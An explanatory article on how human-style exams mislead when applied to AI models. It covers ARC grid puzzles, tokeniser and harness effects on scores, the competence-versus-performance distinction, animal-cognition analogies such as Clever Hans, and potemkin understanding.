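# Designing Evaluations for Minds Unlike Human Minds

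## What an exam assumes about whoever sits it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by setting it tasks and scoring the results. People write most of these tasks and often take them directly from human exams, such as university entrance papers, medical licensing tests and intelligence tests. These exams work fairly well for people. Examiners can usually infer that someone who passes a medical licensing exam can do much that it didn't test, because people learn medicine in broadly similar ways and examiners have long experience of what marks predict. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems. Researchers who design evaluations for minds unlike human minds therefore look for assumptions about human candidates built into a test, ask which of them distort the score, and propose replacements where they can.

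Most of this work concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or works through problems step by step. The model receives numbers instead of letters, because a separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single digits or short groups of digits) and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that developers can compare systems. The main result is usually the percentage of correct answers.

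### "Alien intelligences"

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank argued that it is unclear what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour, and that research on children offers ways to find out. Some researchers call these models alien intelligences, and Frank asked readers to imagine first contact with an alien species. A scientist would want to know whether the aliens share our concepts, understand other minds and can reason about causes. Developmental psychologists have for years studied the same questions in infants, who cannot fill in a questionnaire.

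The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the phrase for a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and extended it to animals. In her abstract, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she explains that the label fits because the models beat people on many benchmarks for humanlike abilities but struggle, in ways people do not, with real tasks that need those abilities. In her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she attributes part of the problem to how the models work. A model may have seen the exam questions during training, or it may piece together an answer from similar questions or exploit an accidental regularity in the test. People who wrote exams for humans had little reason to guard against these things on this scale.

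Comparing language models to extraterrestrials has limits, because the models have learnt almost entirely from human writing. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said on the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence* (Ep. 5) that she is slower than many of her colleagues to say that models are obviously not doing what humans do. She pointed out that people often just learn how to take the SAT, the American college entrance test. Anthropocentric bias means judging a system by human standards without a reason to think those standards apply to it. Calling the system an alien can tempt an evaluator into the opposite mistake of assuming, without a reason, that human standards never apply.

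### A puzzle without words

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a useful exam to examine because its designer, François Chollet, worked hard to keep human peculiarities out of it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The candidate then gets a new input grid and must construct the matching output, including its height and width. A grid can measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours.

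In one puzzle Chollet published, the grids contain several small shapes, and the answer is the shape that appears most often. The candidate is not told this. Chollet left out language, arrows, and pictures of cats or dogs because people have to learn them. Even so, human assumptions enter the puzzle in at least six places: its format, the inference from a few answers to an ability, its difficulty, the definition of success, its concepts, and the values that led someone to set it.

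**Format.** A person who tries the counting puzzle sees a picture, but in nearly all published ARC tests a model gets a table of digits, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Black becomes 0, blue 1, red 2, and so on up to 9. A small red square, which a person takes in at a glance, becomes two 2s in one row and two more in the next. The model receives the rows one after another in a single sequence, so in a grid twenty cells wide, a cell is about twenty tokens away from the one directly below it.

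Tokenisers can make matters worse. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) gives the example "8686, 6868; 7979", where the task is to swap the digits. If the tokeniser treats 86, 68 and 79 as single units, the model gets three unrelated codes and the swap disappears from the input. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, had this problem with ARC. Meta's LLaMA models gave every digit its own token, and older OpenAI models did so if a space preceded each digit, but with the tokeniser of OpenAI's chat models there was no way to guarantee one token per cell. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, cut down their model's list of tokens until digits could no longer merge.

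Digits also carry information that the colours they stand for lack, such as 8 being more than 3. After noticing that models were using such accidental numerical patterns, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as & and @ and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the original ARC set, its score fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. The experiment was preliminary and used a single model, and strings of punctuation may be harder for it to process. Whatever the cause, the choice of symbols, which the designers regarded as arbitrary, changed the score by about 14 points.

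Showing a model the picture does not necessarily put it on equal terms with people. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that images lowered scores, because models confused a given cell in a 20-by-20 grid with its neighbours. Some newer models still have this weakness. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) documents lower scores on the same questions when they are given as images, even for Gemini 3.6 Flash. However, *VISTA* (2026) reports about the same results from images as from grids of numbers, with far fewer tokens, on ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to ARC, which consists of small interactive games. It used a harness built around images, a harness being the software that feeds a model its inputs and passes on its actions. The handicap therefore depends on the model, the harness and the date, so an evaluator has to measure it afresh each time.

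**From answers to ability.** An examiner who asks a system to count coloured shapes wants to draw a larger conclusion from the answer. In psychology, a construct is the general ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, such as analogical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something else, such as memory of the answers or a knack for the format.

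The evidence that exams are valid for people comes largely from correlation. IQ tests and the SAT have well-known faults, but people who do well on them tend to have certain general reasoning skills. Chollet relied on this correlation when he argued that a system able to solve ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from demonstrations, though he called the argument highly speculative. He also listed as a weakness that ARC's validity had not yet been established, meaning that nobody had shown what its scores predict outside the test.

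The correlations hold for humans, and extending them to anything else requires separate evidence. Pavlick gives the example of multiple-choice exams, where "all of the above" is right more often than chance and answers containing "always" or "never" are almost always wrong. A system that combined enough of these regularities could approach a perfect score without knowing the subject. In *Running cognitive evaluations*, Ivanova (2023) asks more generally whether a model that passes a human test for an ability has that ability.

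The question has become pressing because reasoning models have now nearly saturated the original ARC set. *PotARCin* (2026) uses those same puzzles to test whether a system that has inferred a rule can reuse it across closely related applications. Beger and colleagues, using simpler puzzles in the same style, found that models reached correct grids through unintended rules more often than people did.

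**Difficulty.** Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe ARC tasks as "hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans", and they test the puzzles on people to confirm that humans find them easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 13,405 attempts by 407 participants. Of these attempts, 62% succeeded, many of them on puzzles that never entered the final set. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2.

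Puzzles that none of their human testers could solve never reached a machine, even if a machine might have found them simple. The phrase "easy for humans" also needs some care, since Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on the original public evaluation set.

The human standard matters most when someone interprets a failure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats success on tasks that people find hard, combined with failure on tasks that people find easy, as a sign that a system relies on surface features. That follows only if any competent reasoner would find the same tasks easy. Chollet, who created ARC, gives reasons to doubt this. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less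 well in three, and hardly at all in four, so ARC's two-dimensional grids suit them.

The counting puzzle has one correct output and is solved only if every cell matches it. An answer with one wrong cell scores zero, the same as a blank answer. Chollet thought this scoring was too coarse. In 2019 he allowed three trials, partly because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous. The current rules allow two.

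A second or third trial cannot remove the ambiguity, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. If the most common shape in every demonstration also happened to have the highest colour number, "output the shape with the highest number" would fit perfectly, but a person looking at a picture would have no reason to think of it. People prefer the designer's rule because they find it simpler, and Beger and colleagues count this preference for simple combinations of familiar notions among the assumptions built into ARC. ARC-AGI-3 makes the human standard explicit in its scoring formula, which, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), penalises solutions that take more actions than a human baseline.

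**Concepts.** Counting shapes requires deciding what a shape is, for instance whether two red cells that touch only at a corner belong together. Chollet based his puzzles on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people have a few basic systems of assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary geometry. The counting puzzle draws on the assumptions about objects and numbers. Chollet published the list, which few test designers do, and added that a system with fewer of these assumptions should be understood to be at a disadvantage. He admitted that the exact list remains an open problem, and Mitchell notes that psychologists dispute whether the concepts are innate at all. A system that fails the counting puzzle may therefore be unable to infer rules from examples, or it may divide the grid into different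 objects from the ones people see.

**Values.** Somebody also had to decide that this skill deserved a test. Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective", and that people would not see a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with their own. Erica Cartmill, who studies cognition in apes and children at Indiana University, said on the same Santa Fe Institute podcast that people tend to place more value on the things they are good at. She thinks this is often harmless, but it narrows the questions that researchers ask about other species. ARC makes only a slight value judgement, favouring learning from few examples and the rule a person would choose. Value judgements are much more obvious in exams where graders decide whether an essay is good or a moral decision is right.

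### Three claims about human tests

People who object to giving human exams to machines often treat three claims as one: that some of the tests are unfair in their details, that human tests measure the wrong things, and that no test written by people could measure a machine's mind. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and the stronger the claim, the harder that evidence is to find.

An experimenter can check directly whether an exam's details are unfair. She changes a feature unrelated to what the exam is meant to measure, holds everything else fixed and compares the scores. Swapping digits for symbols was one such experiment. A full version would also give both forms to people, but Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tried people on the digit tables. An unfair detail can also favour the machine, as in their finding that GPT-5.2 did better on the standard form.

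An evaluator repairing a test has to decide what it is meant to measure before calling any detail irrelevant. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 leave open whether a harness gives the model raw images, grids of symbols or ready-made summaries of the objects in view. In the counting puzzle, a model given a list of objects would have little left to do except find the rule and count. That is a fair repair if the puzzle is meant to test the discovery of rules, but if it is also meant to test dividing a scene into objects, the list does part of the task for the model.

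To show that human tests measure the wrong things, researchers would have to make these repairs and then find that the scores still fail to predict performance on other tasks that require the same ability. They would need to do this with several tests and several systems, and ideally find another measure that predicts better. Mitchell's observation that benchmark scores rarely predict what models can do in the real world is this kind of evidence. But some of the gap may come from exam questions that leaked into training data, which a private test set can fix without changing what the test measures.

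A stronger form of the claim is that a construct such as fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) describes people but not language models. Evidence for this would be abilities that are correlated in people but not in models. Even then, whether it is the wrong construct to test depends on the purpose. Beger and colleagues argue that systems that have to work with people and explain themselves need abstractions that people share, while a system searching protein sequences for new patterns may do better without them. So an employer and a biologist could reasonably want different exams for the same model.

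The claim that no test written by people could measure such a mind covers every possible test, so no number of failed tests could prove it. Its defenders would need to argue that some ability leaves no trace people could ever score, whether in the system's answers, its actions or its internal workings. Cartmill's account of elephants suggests how hard that would be. Observers had long known that elephants could set out from places too far apart to hear one another and still meet at the same tree at the same time, and some wondered whether the animals planned these meetings many days ahead. Then researchers lowered the frequency of their recording equipment and found rumbles, too low for people to hear, that travel through the ground and that other elephants pick up through cells in the pads of their feet.

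Other abilities could always still be hidden, and the elephant case cannot rule that out. It fits a more modest view, that examiners can widen their tests but never know that the tests are complete. Chollet holds a similar view. He writes that the range of tasks that matter to people is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He treats this as a reason to test for humanlike intelligence and to reject attempts to place every kind of mind on one absolute scale.

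## When a capable system fails the test

When Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with symbols, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 14 points. The model was the same in both runs, so the drop presumably came from the form of the test. In such cases, psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a candidate does on a given test, from competence, which is what the candidate can do under ideal conditions. An evaluator sees only performance and has to infer competence from it.

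Textbooks often treat competence as inner knowledge and performance as the behaviour that reveals it. A student who cheats performs well without the knowledge, and a student who panics has the knowledge but performs badly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024; published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026) leaves knowledge out of the definitions, so the distinction can apply to machines even if they do not have knowledge in this sense. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Somebody still has to choose the standard and decide which conditions count as ideal, and several of the disputes below are about one of those choices.

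Competence and performance can come apart in both directions, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers almost always look in only one. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it memorised the answers. When it does badly, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this conclusion auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, meaning things outside the tested ability that change the result. They suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human abilities too easily. (They also describe a bias about successes, mechanistic chauvinism, in which a critic dismisses a good result because the model reached it by an unhuman method.)

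### Dogs, mirrors and an elephant

Psychologists who compare species have long dealt with this problem. In the mirror test for self-recognition, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal where the animal can see it only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the reflection to examine or remove the mark. Dogs generally ignore the mark. They may have no representation of themselves, or, because they rely heavily on smell, a visible mark with no odour may not matter much to them. Millière and Rathkopf mention another possibility, that an animal can represent itself but has no interest in removing the mark.

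These explanations are guesses until somebody tests them. An experimenter could test the idea about smell by altering a dog's own scent instead of its appearance. She would then have to check that dogs don't just sniff longer at any unfamiliar odour.

Preston Foerder and colleagues had firmer evidence in a 2011 study of three Asian elephants. They put food out of reach and left sticks nearby. One of the elephants, a seven-year-old male, never used the sticks to get the food, but he moved a large plastic cube into place, stood on it and reached the food. An observer who saw only his failure with the sticks could easily have concluded that he was unable to solve the problem. Foerder and colleagues suggested that a stick is a poor tool for an elephant because it finds food by smell and touch with its trunk, which it does less well while gripping something. The other two elephants did not find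 the male's solution, so the study leaves open how common the ability is, but his success showed that he had not failed with the sticks because he was unable to solve the problem.

Comparative psychologists try to make comparisons species-fair, meaning that a test should put similar extra demands on each species. A test can use the same mirror or stick for every animal and still be unfair.

### Extra demands in the task

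A test can also require something of a language model besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf call this an auxiliary task demand. Their example is a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, the psychologist who compared AI models to infants. It examined two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar.

The obvious way is to put two sentences in front of the model, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and tell it to reply with the number of the better one. To do this, the model has to process an instruction about sentences, compare the two and express the result as a 1 or a 2. Hu and Frank's alternative was to skip the question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, so a researcher can work out how probable a whole sentence is by multiplying the probabilities of its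 tokens. With very small numbers it is easier to add up their logarithms:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the sentence, and the upright bar means "given". The model gets the item right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. This method gave different results from the questions across models of different sizes, and its results were often better.

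For Millière and Rathkopf, the question is a demand because it lowers performance, and it is auxiliary because talking about grammar is separate from tracking it. Many fluent speakers would never write "every child have" but could not say which rule it breaks.

Mismatched instructions can produce the same kind of error. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" several words earlier. People did better than the models. But the experimenters gave the people instructions, practice and feedback, and gave the models only the sentences. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen reran the comparison with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on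 sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. A few examples are unlikely to have taught the models English grammar, so the original gap probably reflected the difference in preparation.

Some of these demands are easy to miss because a person would hardly notice them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a demand is trivial only relative to a particular system. They suggest looking at what causes the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when it successfully uses the tested ability, the demand is real for that system, however slight it seems to the examiner.

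### Too little computation

A student who gets a long multiplication wrong in her head may get it right with pen and paper. Language models have a similar limit because of how they produce text. A standard model generates each token by sending its input through a fixed stack of layers once, which allows only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that a single pass is not enough for many problems that require one step after another. If the model writes out intermediate results first, each new token gets its own pass, which can build on the earlier results. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought.

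Developers give reasoning models extra training to use such working, and can set how much of it the models produce. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that a model did better on difficult maths and science questions when they allowed it more tokens for thinking. An evaluator who had tested the model only with a low token limit would have underestimated it.

Written working also adds its own demand, since the model has to put its steps into words. Geiping and colleagues (2025) removed that complication with an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. Millière and Rathkopf describe one item it was given from a test of common sense, in which someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. After a few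 passes through the layers, it rated "jars" as more likely than "glow sticks", but with more passes it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of passes.

Millière and Rathkopf take this as a latent competence that appears once the model has enough computation. It is hard to decide how much is enough. With no limit, a program that tried every possible sequence of moves would count as a competent chess player, though few people would say that it understands the game. "Ideal conditions" therefore cannot mean unlimited computation, and a claim about competence needs a budget, such as a number of tokens or a sum of money. Two evaluators who choose different budgets may disagree about a model without either making a mistake.

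### Interference inside the model

A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from her other language get in the way. Millière and Rathkopf think something similar can happen inside a neural network. Their evidence comes from networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial.

Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on such sums and kept some back to test it. The network memorised the sums it was trained on and also formed a general method that would work for any sum. For a while it still did badly on the unseen sums, because the memorised answers interfered with the method. A tester who saw only these low scores would have said that the network had not learnt to add. Nanda and colleagues could tell that it had, because they had worked out from its internal calculations which method it was using. Its scores peaked only after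 further training had removed the memorised answers.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can use several methods for these sums side by side. Millière and Rathkopf infer that a crude method could worsen the performance of a network that also contains a better one. This is only a possibility, and both studies concern tiny networks that do a single kind of sum. Nobody has a comparably complete account of how a large commercial model answers an exam question, so interference is the hardest to demonstrate of the factors that Millière and Rathkopf describe, although it is the easiest to suggest.

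### The letter-string dispute

If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Researchers have long used such letter-string puzzles to study analogy. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, beat average human accuracy on three of four analogy benchmarks and came close on the other.

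Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models depended on a familiar alphabet, so they rewrote the puzzles with made-up alphabets, which they spelled out for the solver. Some versions changed the order of some letters, and others replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. If g and t swap places, for example, the letter after s is g, and the answer to the puzzle becomes pqrg. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. She concludes that the models' analogical reasoning was much less robust than people's.

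Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles also test counting. In one of their original puzzles, abc becomes abe, so the solver has to move two places along the alphabet. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet many times and can rely on that. In a new alphabet, it has to find the letter's position in a list and count forward, which language models do unreliably unless they can run a program to do it. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, which makes the task easier for them. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the gap.

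The wrong answers could help decide between the two accounts. A model that answers pqrt has used the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one, which supports Lewis and Mitchell's account. If the model instead gives a letter one place too far along the new alphabet, it has probably found the rule and miscounted, as Webb and colleagues would predict. The evaluator could also ask, without the analogy, which letter comes two places after s in the new alphabet, and see whether the model gets that wrong as well.

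Even if difficulty with counting explains the models' failures on letter strings, it cannot easily explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. They also altered Webb's number puzzles and story analogies, and in most cases the GPT models' performance again fell more than people's did. Matching one story to another involves no counting along an alphabet, so a defender of the models would need a different explanation for the story results. These experiments tested GPT-3 and its successors up to 2024. Current reasoning models can write out the new alphabet and number its letters, so they may no longer fail in this way. That improvement would fit the counting explanation, but it would also fit the simpler idea that newer models reason better.

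### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, a change of harness moved the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, by 37 points. The test's games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the ARC tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

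The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. Before choosing a move, Astra reasons in text that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. With the Standard harness, Astra receives all the information it needs to solve the game but has to decide what to write down in visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning available for the next move. It also condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction. A person playing under the Standard conditions would lose her train of thought after every move and have to work from her own notes.

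OpenAI had objected to this in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings and reran Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize ran the later comparison on Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort.

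| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The small differences in the right-hand column mean little, since each ARC Prize score comes from a single run. In the bottom row, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting really switches private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, so something else, perhaps the compaction, must account for much of the gain. ARC Prize changed both features together, so these runs cannot separate their effects. Surprisingly, Astra also did worse on the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that reasons in private and then loses the reasoning writes poorer notes than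 one that never had any, but with a single run at each level, the difference could be due to chance.

Which of the two figures to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To compare models from different companies, ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%. Many reports instead set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's own, as the news site acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9% figure shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so this score is also closer to what its customers get.

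Competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense is harder to determine. The higher score looks like the better estimate, because the Provider Adapter adds no knowledge of the games and only stops the model from losing its own work. It is also the fairer basis for a comparison with people, who kept their memories throughout. ARC Prize's official policy is to test humans and machines by the same procedure as far as possible, but the Standard harness treats them differently in this respect. ARC Prize nevertheless leaves the model to decide what to preserve, because it believes that a future AGI (an artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as a system able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. If choosing what to remember is part of the ability being tested, losing the rest does not excuse a low score.

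The same interface can also put unequal demands on different models. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives scores for newer systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI launched in November, scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Using the Standard harness thus lowered Gemini's score by about 48 points and Astra's by about 30. It also changed the ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leading on the Standard harness at 81.2%.

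### When an excuse is good enough

An evaluator who takes all this seriously could end up unable to fail any model. When a model does badly, its defender can blame the tokeniser, the prompt, the token budget or the harness, and if fixing one of them does not help, she can blame another. No result could then count against the model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept that successes and failures are both only provisional evidence. Against bias in either direction, they quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". That is good advice, but it does not settle what evidence evaluators should require before they accept an excuse.

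At a minimum, someone should show that the score rises when the supposed obstacle is removed and nothing else changes. Foerder did this with the cube, and Lampinen did it with examples. The case is stronger if the defender also predicts in advance which items will improve, because a real obstacle should lower scores most on the items that involve it most. If a model fails letter-string puzzles because it has trouble counting, it should do worse on puzzles that require a move of four places than on those that require a move of one.

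A higher score is not enough, since the repair may have supplied what the candidate was supposed to work out. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had evidently supplied much of the strategy. The Provider Adapter does much better on this check, because OpenAI made its features for general use and Astra's 99.9% came from games that ARC Prize does not publish. According to TNW, a harness that Nvidia built for Claude Opus 5 took the model from 30.2% to clearing every level, and that harness would be worth checking in the same way.

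An excuse for a failure also needs evidence beyond the failure itself. If the only evidence that a model cannot count is that it fails letter-string puzzles, the explanation is circular. Independent evidence could come from a separate counting task or from inside the network, as in the clock-arithmetic study. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct method, but outsiders do not have the necessary access to most commercial models.

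Whether an obstacle lies outside the ability being tested depends partly on how the ability is defined, and an evaluator can easily adjust the definition after seeing the score. The best safeguard is to write down what the ability includes before running the test. If ARC Prize and OpenAI had agreed before the launch whether managing one's own memory counted as part of the ability, they would have had much less to argue about.

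Even a well-tested explanation for a failed test may not last, as research on infants shows. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* follows one case over 17 years. In 2007 researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet show reached for a puppet that helped another one up a hill rather than one that pushed it down. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top only when it had been helped. When they changed when the climber bounced, the babies' choices changed accordingly. J. K. Hamlin, who led the original study, answered in 2015 with new experiments, which suggested that small changes in Scarf's version had kept the babies from seeing that the climber had a goal. She was appealing to an auxiliary factor, and she had data to support it. Then in 2024 a group of 37 laboratories repeated the original study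 with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell points out that AI researchers rarely put their claims through this many rounds of testing.

Hu and Frank's way of measuring grammar has been through at least one such round of testing and retesting. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether individual sentences were grammatical. The people were more accurate. The models tended to say yes whatever the sentence, and often changed their answers when asked again. Hu, working with another group, then retested the models by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, and reported scores at or near the maximum. On this view, the models had done poorly because of how they were questioned, not because of a poor grasp of grammar.

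In their reply, Leivada and colleagues, who included members of the Dentella team, accused Hu's group of a double standard. They argued that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give the better sentence of a pair the higher probability. To test the models on single sentences too, Leivada and colleagues looked for a cut-off in total surprisal (the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability) that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off sorted 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. Dentella and colleagues had got 59% and 56% by asking the models directly. For the 13 models that Hu and Frank had used, the best cut-offs sorted between 55% and 61% correctly.

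However, the single cut-off has an auxiliary factor of its own. Surprisal adds up over a sentence, so a long, correct sentence with rare words will often have a higher total than a short, incorrect one. A model could therefore detect every error and still fail this test. Researchers pair sentences to remove this problem. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a pair differs from people in the ability being tested.

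They are right about that, and their objection weakens the claim that the models judge grammar as people do. It weakens much less the narrower claim that the models are sensitive to grammatical errors, which the pairs do support. Leivada and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the results from the pairs, that well-formed sentences are more common in the training text. Pairs made of words that hardly ever occur together would be a better test, because the model could not have seen either sentence often. For many commercial models, though, outsiders cannot run any version of the probability test. OpenAI stopped releasing the full probabilities for most of its models, so Hu's group had to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 questions instead.

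## When a system passes without the ability

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic. People asked him questions, and he tapped out the answers with a hoof. He could also read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

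The psychologist Oscar Pfungst had found the explanation by 1907, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. He varied the conditions under which people questioned the horse. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. People who knew the answer changed their expression slightly, and apparently involuntarily, when Hans had tapped enough times, which cued him to stop. Even when Pfungst tried to keep his own face still, the horse could read it.

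Hans had learnt a difficult skill other than arithmetic. His examiners credited him with arithmetic because a person would have needed it to give the same answers. An auxiliary factor can hide an ability, as the sticks did with the elephant, but it can also lead to correct answers without the ability, as it did with Hans. A language model may also reach the right answers by a method its examiners have not considered.

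### Why a short exam works for people

Students misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a teacher can expose them all with a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a formal argument about when the same questions are a valid test for a machine.

They begin with X, the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to a concept. For haiku, X includes every poem that might be one. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where 1 means a string is valid and 0 means it isn't. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

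A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds for every f in F_h:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

No person who misunderstands the concept would judge every string in S correctly. S is minimal, meaning that if any string were removed, someone who misunderstands the concept could judge all the remaining strings correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches the correct interpretation, f\*, on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

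Mancoridis and colleagues define a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only three ways, and an examiner has three poems to choose from. The table shows who would call each poem a haiku.

| Interpretation | Poem about the moon (5-8-5) | Poem about a bus (5-7-5) | Poem ending in a year (5-7-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definition | no | yes | yes |
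| Person: the middle line has eight syllables | yes | no | no |
| Person: any three short lines will do | yes | yes | yes |
| Person: 5-7-5, but only about nature | no | no | no |
| Machine: 5-7-5, with each digit counting as one syllable | no | yes | no |

The moon and bus poems form a keystone set for these people. Anyone who expects eight syllables, or accepts any three short lines, gets the moon poem wrong. Anyone who insists on nature gets the bus poem wrong. The machine gets both right. Now the examiner shows it the other poem:

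Smoke on the platform
my father waves from the train
1999

A person reads the last line as a year, which has five syllables. The machine counts four and rejects the poem.

The examiner could add this poem to her test, but that would catch only this mistake. Three poems have eight possible patterns of yes and no, and n poems have 2ⁿ. If a machine could have any of these patterns, she would have to test it on every poem. Her exam can be short for people because they have very few of the possible patterns.

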